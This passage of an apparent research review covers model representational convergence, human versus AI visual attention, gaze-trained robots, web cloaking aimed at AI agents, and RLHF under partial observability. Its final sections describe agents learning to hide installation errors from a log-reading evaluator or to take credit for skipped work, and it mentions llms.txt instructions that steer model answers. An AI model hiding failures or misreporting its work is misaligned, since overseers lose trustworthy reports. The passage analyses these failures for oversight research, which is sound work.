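Shi and colleagues found this in real model families. Among the LLaMA-1 language models, the correlation between size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85 after the correction. Among the Pythia models, whose scores grew faster than the threshold, it fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of each network, the corrected CKA trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

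That seems right, since their own results are also fragile. Two of the four families had only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. In a third family, BLOOMZ, another common way of normalising the embeddings reversed the middle-layer trends in both neighbour overlap (from 0.84 to −0.92) and CKA (from 0.70 to −1.00). So even the local convergence that both teams report depends on how researchers process the embeddings.

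*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* argues that the important contrast is between structure and distance, rather than between local and global. It joins all the items in each model into a single tree using the shortest possible links, then counts the links that two models' trees share. This count also grew with capability after the correction, but the growth flattened when the researchers counted only shared links of similar length. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so although the tree is meant to capture global structure, most of the agreement it measures is the same local agreement measured again.

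The agreement is also small. When Shi and colleagues compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a set of 256, the median overlap between vision and language models was 9%, where chance would give 4%. With 16,384 pictures it was below 1%, though still about fourteen times chance. *Back into Plato's Cave* takes this kind of drop as evidence that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of it to the test, because the ten nearest of 16,384 pictures are much closer together than the ten nearest of 256, which makes agreement on them harder.

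Models that represent a problem similarly may still process it differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models, and later to two larger ones. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Outside mathematics, the models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on problems that most got right.

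The high score before the decision is weak evidence of a shared understanding. In a separate comparison, pairs of untrained networks scored 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained pairs, so much of the similarity may come from the networks' design. The later drop is harder to dismiss, because a model's embeddings have the same length before and after the decision. Some of the drop may reflect the models' different vocabularies, which matter more as a model prepares its output. The later representations differ, which suggests different reasoning but doesn't establish it.

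### Convergence with people

None of these comparisons between models includes a person. Models learn from much the same photographs and text, with similar objectives, so they could converge on a structure that people don't use.

The limited evidence suggests that capability alone does not make models more human-like. As E and colleagues note, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found in 2022 that a vision model's size and architecture made essentially no difference to its agreement with people's similarity judgements, while its training data and objective mattered much more. Mehta and Bonner's eight-group networks fit this pattern, since they were small and learned from less data than the models they outperformed.

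The AligNet researchers also tested two general-purpose multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Levels. Both roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models before alignment, but did substantially worse than the much smaller AligNet students. Newer models may do better, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than a fine-tuned image classifier, which suggests that human-like categories don't come automatically with capability.

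Aligning models with people seems to make the models more like each other. Before AligNet, models with different training objectives had quite different similarity structures, and afterwards their structures were much closer. Nobody has shown the reverse, that making models more like each other makes them more like people.

### What current models misperceive

Counting the mugs on a desk has a right answer, unlike judging similarity. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy and gave them to 18 current models. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. There are 136 original questions, each with three close variants. At least three of four people had to solve each original, which typically took them about a minute.

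The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, compared with 90.8% for people on the original questions. But when a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, the average for the five fell to 85.8%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The people answered only once, so there is no equivalent figure for them.

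About 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving the picture, including 31% from misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% from miscounting. A language model assigned these causes, and a second one assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, were a recurring problem. In the terms used for the desk, the model fails to treat each key as a separate entity, or loses track of where an entity is.

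More reasoning does little to correct such errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score for consistent success fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3.1 on visual ones. This suggests that visual information is often lost or garbled before the reasoning begins.

Asking again doesn't always help either. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so nearly all of its errors were on questions it got wrong every time. It answered at least one question correctly in every family. It has the general ability to count or locate things but fails on particular pictures, which makes its errors hard for a user to predict.

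What people find difficult is a poor guide to where a model will fail. On the original questions, including those later dropped as too hard, people did worst on mathematics and symbol manipulation (76%) and best on vision (84%). Models did best on mathematics (98%) and worst on vision (83%). The percentages come from different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between people's and models' accuracy was −0.64. Someone who judges a task's difficulty by their own experience will therefore tend to check the agent's work in the wrong places.

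Different models sometimes misperceive the same thing. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three. Kelly and colleagues had selected questions that at least one model got wrong, which makes shared failures easier to find. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports more varied failures. It tested eleven strong models on 518 questions about pictures that at least 85% of people answered correctly. All eleven models answered 261 of the questions correctly, and nine or more of them failed only two. A second model could therefore catch many of the first one's mistakes.

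In the same study, all eleven models correctly answered 18 questions that at most half of the people got right. Half of these came from V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures.

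## Do people and AI systems attend to the same parts of a scene?

A person and an agent can divide a desk into the same entities and still attend to different ones. Someone watching the mug may not notice that the laptop has moved, even though they know what a laptop is. Comparing attention in people and AI systems is hard because researchers use the word "attention" for three different things.

Researchers usually measure a person's attention by their gaze. An eye tracker records where the eyes point, often hundreds of times a second, and researchers pick out the *fixations*, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Gaze is an incomplete record of attention because people can also keep track of things they aren't looking at, which psychologists call *covert attention*.

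In a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current models, attention is a set of weights. The network divides a picture into small patches and represents each patch, and each piece of text, by an embedding. When it updates one embedding, it mixes in information from others, and the weights set how much each contributes. Researchers can read these weights directly, but there are a great many of them, because each layer contains several *attention heads* and every head computes its own weights.

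The third meaning of attention is the set of input regions that most affect a model's output. Researchers blur or cover one region at a time and measure how much the output changes. The resulting *saliency map* may differ considerably from the attention weights. For example, a robot could place a large attention weight on a bright lamp even though covering the lamp would not change its route.

### How researchers compare attention maps

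Whatever the source, the result is a map with a number for each part of the picture, and researchers can correlate a person's map with a model's. Two other common scores use only the places where people fixated. Suppose a picture of the desk has four patches, and a model's map gives the mug 7, the lamp 5, the laptop 3 and the wall 1. A person fixates the mug once and the laptop once.

- *Normalised scanpath saliency* (NSS) rescales the model's map so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, then averages the values where the person looked. The rescaled values are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the score is (1.34 − 0.45)/2, or 0.45. A score of 0 is chance, and there is no fixed maximum.
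- *Area under the curve* (AUC) is the probability that a random fixated place has a higher value than a random unfixated one. The mug beats both the lamp and the wall, but the laptop beats only the wall. That is three comparisons out of four, or 0.75, where chance is 0.5.

AUC depends only on the order of the values. If the mug's value rose from 7 to 70, AUC would stay at 0.75 while NSS would rise to 0.58. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) explains that, for the same reason, AUC ignores low values spread over places where nobody looked, whereas NSS penalises them.

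People also tend to look near the middle of any picture, so a map that is brightest in the middle can score well on both. *Shuffled AUC* corrects for this by taking its comparison places from fixations on other pictures, which also cluster in the middle.

### Game-playing agents and human players

*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares the attention of expert players with that of agents that had learned six Atari video games by trial and error. The experts' games advanced slowly enough for them to look around before each move. But agents get into situations that experts avoid, so the researchers trained a network to predict the experts' gaze and used its predictions in the comparison. To measure the agents' attention, they blurred small regions of the screen and measured how much this changed the agent's last internal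 representation before it chose an action.

The agents' maps became more human-like with training, as their average correlation with the predicted human maps rose from 0.17 to 0.32. During training, this similarity rose and fell with the game score, with an average correlation of 0.81. This doesn't show that human-like attention caused the better play, since training improves both.

The comparison was more informative about failures. Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life, excluding one game that the agents played almost perfectly. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agents' maps were less human-like in these frames than usual, and in one example the agent overlooked an enemy that the human map highlighted. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the maps were more human-like than usual. The agent's map covered the approaching ghost, but the agent still ran into it. A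 designer would need to improve perception in the first case and decisions in the second, but couldn't distinguish the two from the score alone.

### The goal changes where people and models look

Goals make a large difference to attention, though Born and colleagues left them out of their work on similarity judgements. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested two models that process pictures and text, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B, on 4,887 everyday scenes. Ten people had searched each scene for an object, such as a bottle, and ten others had viewed it freely to remember it for a later test. Zhang gave the models similar instructions and asked them to list the points they would examine. Neither model had special training on gaze.

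The table gives the average correlations between the models' maps and people's, with Qwen first and Gemma second.

| Model's goal | People's goal | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Search | 0.73, 0.70 | 0.45, 0.40 |
| Search | Free viewing | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.19, 0.22 |
| Free viewing | Free viewing | 0.48, 0.43 | 0.48, 0.42 |
| Free viewing | Search | 0.35, 0.31 | 0.35, 0.27 |

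Both models matched people better when the goals were the same. The high figures for searches with the object present are the least surprising, because the model was instructed to point at the object if it was visible, and people look at it too. When there is no bottle in the picture, a model can match people only if it has learned roughly where bottles tend to be. For comparison, a network trained on the human fixations in this dataset reached 0.68 with the object present and 0.54 with it absent.

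These maps come from the models' answers, so they show that a model can predict where people would look, but not that it processes the picture that way. Zhang also built maps from the attention weights, using layers chosen on 54 other pictures. These matched people less well overall but still matched better when the goals agreed.

The order of the points hardly matched the order of people's fixations during search. Qwen often concluded that the object was absent before listing places where it might have been, whereas people have to move their eyes to find out whether it is there.

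### Some of the match comes from simple habits

A model may match people's gaze just by favouring the middle of the picture. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 photographs of people. Of their 49 participants, 22 described each scene and 27 said what a person in it was paying attention to. The researchers trained four small captioning models on the same tasks and tested two larger models, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B.

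The researchers expressed each score as a percentage of the agreement between two people, which was itself low (a correlation of about 0.25 in the describing task). The "centre" baseline is the average of all fixations on the other 199 photographs, so it is the same blob for almost every picture. They then recomputed the scores after removing what this baseline could explain.

| Map | Describing | Centre removed | Finding what someone attends to | Centre removed |
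|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre baseline | 94% | −3% | 74% | −2% |
| Outlines of people | 80% | 72% | 98% | 92% |
| Best captioning model | 89% | 54% | 89% | 68% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 94% | 89% | 86% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66% | 32% | 76% | 54% |

When people described a scene, a blob at the center of the image predicted their gaze better than any of the four captioning models did. Correcting for this tendency to look at the middle removed much of the best captioning model's score but almost none of Molmo's. The tendency therefore explains only part of the match between people and models, and how much it explains varies a lot between models.

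The best captioning model also spread its attention weights almost evenly over about 195 of the 196 image patches, whereas the gaze of people describing a scene covered the equivalent of 26. The model could still score well because Christian and colleagues used a rank correlation, in which tiny differences between patches count as much as large ones. Captioning models that used a transformer to write the text concentrated their attention more, but in less human-like places.

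For every transformer, including Molmo and Qwen, the researchers reported the single attention head that best matched people's gaze. They checked on separate pictures that the choice wasn't due to chance. Even so, the scores describe only each model's most human-like head, not the whole model.

Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, recorded where ten students looked in 33 pictures of places such as streets and corridors, some with hazards. They asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to predict where people would look. Its prediction maps had an average correlation of 0.52 with the students' gaze, a normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) of 0.99 and an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.81. Gemini Pro scored higher on all three measures (0.57, 1.13 and 0.84), and Claude scored lowest of the four models tested (0.43, 0.83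 and 0.78).

These results can't establish that the models share people's sense of danger. The models were prompted to give high weights to hazards, faces and vehicles, and to favour the centre slightly. The only baseline was chance, so simply giving high weights to the middle of every picture might have scored well too. The students expected to choose the pictures they liked most and least, so they weren't looking for hazards.

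### Do attention maps show what a model uses?

People supervising an agent might check its attention map to see whether it has noticed a laptop. That works only if the highlighted regions affect what the agent does. Researchers can test this by covering those regions and seeing whether performance falls.

The results so far are mixed. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model with a component trained to find relevant regions of an image. Covering the regions the component highlighted cut accuracy on V*, a test of small details in large pictures, from 83.8% to 36.5%. Covering the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%. In this case the highlighted regions were a good guide to what the model relied on, but V* makes a large drop likely because a question about one small object can't be answered once that object is hidden.

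*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that covering the 30% of image patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points in models with three to seven billion parameters. But the concentration of attention had almost no correlation (0.001) with whether the answer was right, so an attention map focused on a few patches gives a user no reason to trust the answer.

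*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applied three stricter tests to medical models that interpret chest X-rays. The highlighted regions had to overlap with the abnormality more than with randomly placed boxes, they had to match outlines drawn by radiologists, and covering them had to change the output. Every vision-language model failed at least one test, while simpler classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports errors similar to that of the agent that "saw" the ghost and ran into it, in which the attention map picked out the correct region but the text gave it an incorrect attribute.

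### Gaze heads

The results may be mixed partly because only some attention heads matter for a given purpose. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) looked for heads whose attention follows whatever the model is describing. They used comic strips with six panels in a row and Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 heads (32 in each of 36 layers).

They asked the model about each panel in turn. For every head, they recorded A(k, k), the attention it gave to panel k when the question was about panel k, and averaged over the panels:

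gaze score = [A(1,1) + A(2,2) + … + A(6,6)] / 6

An attention head scores highly only if it attends to the picture and moves to the correct panel each time. The researchers called the 100 highest-scoring heads *gaze heads*. When the model freely told the story of a comic strip, the attention of these heads moved from panel to panel along with the text.

Gandikota and Bau tested whether the heads controlled the description by forcing all 100 to attend to one chosen panel. They then asked the model what was happening in the strip, without specifying a panel. The model described the chosen panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Redirecting 100 random other heads had no such effect, and redirecting all 1,152 produced gibberish. Redirecting only the top five gaze heads worked 36% of the time.

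The researchers could switch panels in the middle of an answer. The model kept numbering its descriptions 1, 2, 3 as usual, but described whichever panel the researchers had directed the heads to. The method also worked on ordinary photographs, where the model named the object in the chosen region 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when the researchers redirected other heads.

Changing the attention changed the description, which is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between maps. The result also suggests that averaging the weights of all heads into one map may hide the few heads that matter.

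But not every model has such heads. Redirection worked 69% to 83% of the time in four sizes of Qwen3-VL, and 63% to 69% of the time in Ovis1.5, Qwen2-VL and InternVL3.5. It worked only 39% and 35% of the time in two LLaVA models and 8% of the time in Bunny-3B. In the LLaVA models and Bunny, the part that processes images stayed fixed while the rest of the model learned to use it, and Gandikota and Bau suspect this is the reason. Ovis and Bunny start from the same image network, but it was trained further only in Ovis. The models differ in other ways too, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

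Despite their name, gaze heads have no established connection with human gaze. The experiment did not include eye tracking, and the heads might follow the description while attending to parts of an object that people ignore.

### Does training on human gaze help?

If people look at what matters for a task, their gaze might teach a robot what matters. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, tried this with models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

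total loss = action error + λ · Σ G_j · log(G_j / S_j)

Here G_j is the share of human gaze that falls on patch j, and S_j is the share of the model's attention there. The sum is zero only when the two match everywhere, and λ sets how much a mismatch counts. The robot doesn't need gaze data after training.

With the penalty, the ten patches that received the most attention contained 51% of the gaze on average, up from 19%. Average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. On a real robot, success rose from 32% to 44% for putting a cube on a plate, from 64% to 72% for putting a cup in a container, and from 30% to 40% for putting several cups in a container.

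In the LIBERO tasks that vary where the bowl starts, success rose from 50% to 100% when the bowl started next to the plate but fell from 80% to 73% when it started in a drawer. The increase next to the plate accounts for about half of the average gain across the ten positions.

The strength of the penalty mattered even more. The model reached the 90.8% above with λ at 0.001, but only 41.6% with λ at 10. At 0.01 it reached 82.2%, about the same as with no gaze at all. Gaze seems to be useful as long as the model isn't forced to follow it closely.

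The study used gaze predicted by a network trained on video of people performing tasks, rather than gaze recorded from the robot's operators. When Pani and Yang replaced this network with one designed to predict where people look in still pictures, the gain almost vanished (86.3%, against 85.9% with no gaze, on the tasks that vary the bowl's position). This fits Zhang's finding that gaze depends on the goal.

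*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has since used real gaze. Twenty people operated a robot remotely while an eye tracker recorded where they looked on the robot's camera feed, which gave 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks. Training on this gaze raised the average success rate on 18 real tasks from 48.1% to 58.6%.

The comparison was also harder because the operator saw one camera view at a time, while the robot's model received several. The researchers had to use the distance to the object and the positions of the cameras to work out where each gaze point would fall in the other views. Where this failed, for example because the object was outside another camera's view, they used the centre of the image instead.

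### When an agent should look where people don't

Some of what people look at is of little use to a robot. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) compared gaze data recorded while people demonstrated a task using different devices. When people did the task naturally, their gaze data improved the robot's performance, but data from some of the devices made it worse than using no gaze data. This is probably because people who control a robot through a device spend time watching its gripper, which the robot can already locate from its joint sensors.

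People also spend less time looking at things they can remember. In the Atari study, agents that gave great weight to distant rewards attended to the number of lives left in *Breakout*, which people rarely looked at. Players can check the display occasionally and remember it, but an agent with little memory has to read it from the current screen. Attending to more of the screen doesn't always improve scores, though. In *Seaquest*, an agent that attended less to the oxygen gauge and more to nearby enemies scored 15% higher than the standard agent.

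An agent can also use details that people can't make out. In *HumanVQA*, each of the 20 models correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong, even though the people had read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. For the eleven strongest models, 76% of these questions came from three benchmarks that supplied 30% of all questions, and many were about small things in large pictures. The participants couldn't zoom in, which probably explains part of the difference. A robot with a high-resolution camera has the same advantage over someone watching from across the room, and would lose some of that advantage if it attended only to where the person looks.

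The most important case for safety is when the person overlooks a hazard. People plan with a simplified version of the situation, and their gaze follows that version, so someone watching a mug may miss a cable stretched across its path. A robot that has learned to ignore whatever its operator ignores would miss the cable too. Success rates on tasks like moving a mug wouldn't reveal the problem unless the tests included such hazards.

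The penalty that Pani and Yang used can discourage the robot from attending to both the mug and the cable. Attention has to sum to 1, so any attention to the cable leaves less for the mug. If all the gaze is on the mug and the robot divides its attention equally between the two, the sum in the formula is log 2, or about 0.69, and the robot is penalised as if it had made a mistake. A small λ makes this penalty slight. Guo and colleagues had recommended an objective that encourages an agent to attend where people look but doesn't penalise it for attending elsewhere too.

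## What happens when the person and the agent receive different views?

A person or an agent can attend only to what reaches them in some form. The robot and its owner face the same desk, and the owner can walk round to check what the camera sees. When someone sends an agent to read a web page, the site can send the agent one page and its user another, and the user usually doesn't check what the agent received. Different views also matter when people judge an agent's work from an incomplete record, because training on those judgements can teach the agent to exploit what the record leaves out. Both are cases of *partial observability*, in which observations do not reveal the whole state.

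### Does an agent get the page its user would see?

A website can send different pages to a person and an agent that request the same address, because every request includes a line of text naming the software that made it. A browser sends a name such as Chrome, while the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT users sends the name ChatGPT-User. Sending different pages to different names is called *cloaking*. When someone asks an agent about a hotel's cancellation policy, the agent may therefore report what it read on a page the user would not have seen. The user assumes, usually without thinking about it, that the pages are the same.

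Spammers have long used cloaking, which shows one page to a search engine's crawler and another to people. Anyone who clicked on the search result saw the page meant for people and could notice the trick, but someone who reads only an agent's answer sees neither page.

In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, a study from November 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray tested the assumption that a person and an agent receive the same page. They requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites as Chrome and under 15 other identities, one after another, within a minute or two. In the main comparison, the software and network address stayed the same, so a consistent difference between the pages sent to ChatGPT-User and Chrome had to come from the name given in the request.

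Pages also change between visits for ordinary reasons, such as rotating headlines and advertisements. The researchers therefore fetched each page as Chrome both before and after the other requests, and calculated

excess difference = min[d(agent, Chrome 1), d(agent, Chrome 2)] − d(Chrome 1, Chrome 2)

Here d measures how much the five-word sequences in two copies of a page differ, from 0 if the copies contain the same sequences to 1 if they share none. Suppose the two Chrome copies of a news page differ by 0.10. If the agent's copy differs from the closer of them by 0.12, the excess is 0.02, below the study's threshold of 0.05. If it differs by 0.60, the excess is 0.50 and the page counts as altered. The study used a separate count to detect text added to the agent's copy.

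The study also included a third Chrome request, made at a random point among the others. Any special treatment the method found for this request had to be a false alarm. The corrected method raised false alarms on 0.9% of sites, compared with 7.2% for the uncorrected method. The uncorrected method flagged AI names on 7.7% to 8.9% of sites, only slightly above its false alarm rate, so it could hardly tell cloaking from a changed headline.

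| Name in the request | Sites that refused | Sites that sent an altered page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (third request) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| GPTBot (collects training data) | 26.2% | 4.3% |

ChatGPT-User got the same page as Chrome on 74% of sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. These percentages are of the 4,705 distinct sites that the researchers could measure, since many of the 10,000 addresses share a site with another address or don't lead to ordinary pages. Most of the alterations had little to do with AI, because the unknown bot also got an altered page on 2.9% of sites.

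A smaller share of less popular sites, 8% to 11%, refused requests from the programs that fetch pages for AI users. In a smaller sample of sites, 16% of homepages refused ChatGPT-User's requests from a home connection, and 12% refused them from a data centre.

### Why sites refused, and what it did to the answers

Many site owners pay a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai to deliver their pages and filter out unwanted traffic. These two companies served 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Sites using Akamai refused the unknown bot 32% of the time and ChatGPT-User 45% of the time, which suggests a general rule against bots. Sites using Cloudflare refused the unknown bot 0.9% of the time and ChatGPT-User 27%, which suggests a rule that blocks AI bots by name.

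These rules often differ from the policies that sites state in robots.txt, a file listing the automated visitors they don't want. For the programs that fetch pages for AI users, 88% of refusals came from sites whose robots.txt did not exclude those programs.

Many of the refusals were probably meant to block impostors. Chen and colleagues sent their requests under the names ChatGPT-User and Claude-User, but not from addresses that OpenAI or Anthropic had published, so a filter could reasonably treat them as false. To test this, they asked Anthropic's own fetcher to retrieve 180 pages that sites had refused to give their version of Claude-User. It retrieved 77% of the pages and declined to fetch another 14%, while sites blocked only 2%.

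The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of what ChatGPT's users experience. It applies to agents that give an AI name but can't prove it, which may include agents built on open frameworks. Such agents also have an incentive to give a false name, since 61% of the refusals of AI names disappeared when the same software identified itself as Chrome.

The researchers then measured how the differences affected agents' answers. They gave six open-weight language models the browser's copy of a page and the agent's copy, and asked them to summarize the page and say what the site offers. Another model judged whether a user would get materially different information. Even two browser copies of the same page led to such a difference up to 25% of the time, so they subtracted that rate.

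After this correction, answers differed materially for 83% to 100% of refused pages, 61% to 78% of shortened pages and 31% to 60% of pages with replaced text. The sample included only 38 refused pages, but their high rate is unsurprising because the models had only a block notice to work from.

Altered pages are rarer but harder to deal with. An agent can tell its user that a site refused it, but it can't tell from a single copy that a page differs from the user's. In the clearest case, a major news publisher included a bank's sponsored text in the page it sent to requests under every AI name, while browsers and Googlebot got the page without it. An agent could repeat that advertising to a user who wouldn't see it on the page. Chen and colleagues suggest that services answering questions from the web should also fetch each page as a browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's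 copy.

### The same page in different forms

Even if a site sends the person and the agent the same page, the person sees it on a display, while the agent may read its underlying structure, including text that the display leaves out. Browsers run a page's scripts before displaying it, but some programs that fetch pages for AI systems don't, so a page that loads its text by script may reach the agent almost empty.

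A screenshot is closer to what the user sees, but a model and a person may still notice different things in it. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents See Differently* that content in mobile app interfaces could influence agents' actions, although none of the participants noticed it unprompted. Watching the screen while an agent works is therefore a weaker safeguard than it may seem.

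Some of the text that influences agents is public, but few users would think to look for it. Chen and colleagues found that 17% of the domains they reached publish llms.txt, a file meant for language models. On about 70 sites, this file includes instructions, such as how to describe the site or which products to recommend. When the instructions were included, the share of answers that followed them rose by about 7 percentage points. The increase was about the same when the researchers told the model to treat retrieved text as untrusted.

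### Training on what evaluators can see

Different views can have a more lasting effect when the agent is trained on people's judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of behaviours, a system fits a reward function to their choices, and the agent learns to maximise that function.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from human evaluators who watched on video. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts that the hand was sometimes only in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The evaluators approved, so the feedback rewarded the wrong behaviour. An agent can learn this behaviour without representing the camera or the evaluators, because training reinforces whatever gets approval.

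Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this problem into a mathematical model. Let s be everything that happens in one run of a task, and let G(s) be its true *return*, the total reward it deserves by the evaluator's own preferences. The evaluator sees only the observations o, and forms a belief B(s | o), the probability of each possible run given those observations. The evaluator's score for what they saw is the average return over the runs they consider possible:

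V(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

When the evaluator compares observations o and o′, they prefer o with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β[V(o) − V(o′)]))

where β sets how reliably they choose the higher score. With β = 1, they choose an option that is 2 points better 88% of the time.

Standard RLHF ignores the difference between s and o. It treats the evaluator's score as a score of the run that happened, although the evaluator was scoring the runs they thought might have happened. Lang and colleagues proved that, if each state always produces the same observation and there are enough comparisons, the system learns how good each run looks to the evaluator. The agent then learns to maximise this apparent return.

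### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can *overestimate* a run, when the run's apparent return is higher than its true return, or *underestimate* it. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures by comparing the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, with the truly best policy.

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the evaluator overestimates the agent's runs by more on average, and the runs look better as a result.
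- *Overjustification* means that the evaluator underestimates the agent's runs by less on average, but their true return is lower. The agent gives up something of value to avoid looking worse than it is.

Neither definition depends on what the agent intends. A doctoral student overjustifies, for example, by spending an entire weekly hour with a supervisor proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

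At least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. For any policy,

average apparent return − average true return = average overestimation − average underestimation

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly best policy, so the difference between its apparent and true returns is larger. Because this difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, the policy must have higher overestimation, lower underestimation, or both. Higher overestimation is deceptive inflation here because the policy also looks better, and lower underestimation is overjustification because the policy is also truly worse.

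The failures would not arise if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences. Such an evaluator could work out the agent's average return without watching it. Real evaluators have to infer what the agent did from what they see.

### A hidden failure that scores better than a visible one

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, software that uses a graphics card for general computing. The evaluator sees only a log. If the agent suppresses error messages, a failed installation leaves no trace in the log.

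Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed attempt to install CUDA loses 5 points, and in this version of the example, hiding the failure loses 1 more. If the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there or to have hidden a failure.

| What happened after the drivers were installed | What the log shows | True return | Evaluator's score |
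|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Both installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed visibly | Drivers installed, then an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers installed | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped | Drivers installed | 1 | −2 |

The score of −2 is the average of −5 and 1. Hiding the failure makes the run worse by 1 point, but it raises the evaluator's score by 2.

The policy that looks best depends on how likely the installation is to succeed and how suspicious the evaluator is. The next table compares the case above, where the chance of success is 50%, to one where success is unlikely and the evaluator is 90% sure that a log mentioning only the drivers hides a failure.

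| Policy | True (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent | True (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the evaluator's suspicion is 50%, the agent learns to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. It would learn to show them only if that suspicion rose above about 83% (five in six). The threshold is lower if people mind concealment more. It would be 50% if the penalty for hiding a failure were 5 points instead of 1.

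But more suspicion can cause a different problem. With 90% suspicion and a 10% chance that the next installation succeeds, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. The evaluator would mistake stopping for a hidden failure, so the agent learns to attempt the installation with errors visible, even though it will probably fail. In this case of overjustification, the agent gives up 3.5 points to avoid looking dishonest.

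These results come from a small model with a simulated evaluator, so they show how the failures can arise but not how common they are. Lang and Forré also cite a 2024 study with real people, by Wen and others, in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

### When feedback still reveals what people want

If the designers know what the evaluator believes, they can interpret the feedback in light of that belief. For example, if they know the evaluator thought the simulated hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the approval as approval of grasping.

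Lang and colleagues worked out how much this can recover. Feedback depends on the true returns only through the averages V(o). If two sets of returns give the same average for every possible observation, the evaluator would make the same choices under both, and no number of comparisons could tell them apart. The *ambiguity* is the set of differences G′ between returns that satisfy

Σ B(s | o) · G′(s) = 0 for every observation o

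and that could come from some assignment of rewards to states. If the only such difference is zero, the feedback determines the true returns up to an added constant, which makes no difference to which policy is best.

The CUDA example is still ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, because there were no errors to suppress. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, the feedback reveals only their average value, which is 10. Both could be worth 10, but values of 0 without suppression and 20 with it would produce the same feedback. An agent trained on the values 0 and 20 would suppress errors, even though its designers had modelled the evaluator's beliefs correctly.

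In another example, an agent installs Python and may then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the agent had skipped it. The agent can produce a detailed log as proof, but the evaluator would rather not read one. If the NumPy installation has a 50% chance of success and the detailed log carries a 1-point penalty, standard training produces one of two bad results. If the evaluator thinks a log without a NumPy message has more than a 30% chance of indicating success, the agent learns to skip NumPy and take credit for installing it. Otherwise, it learns to write the detailed log.

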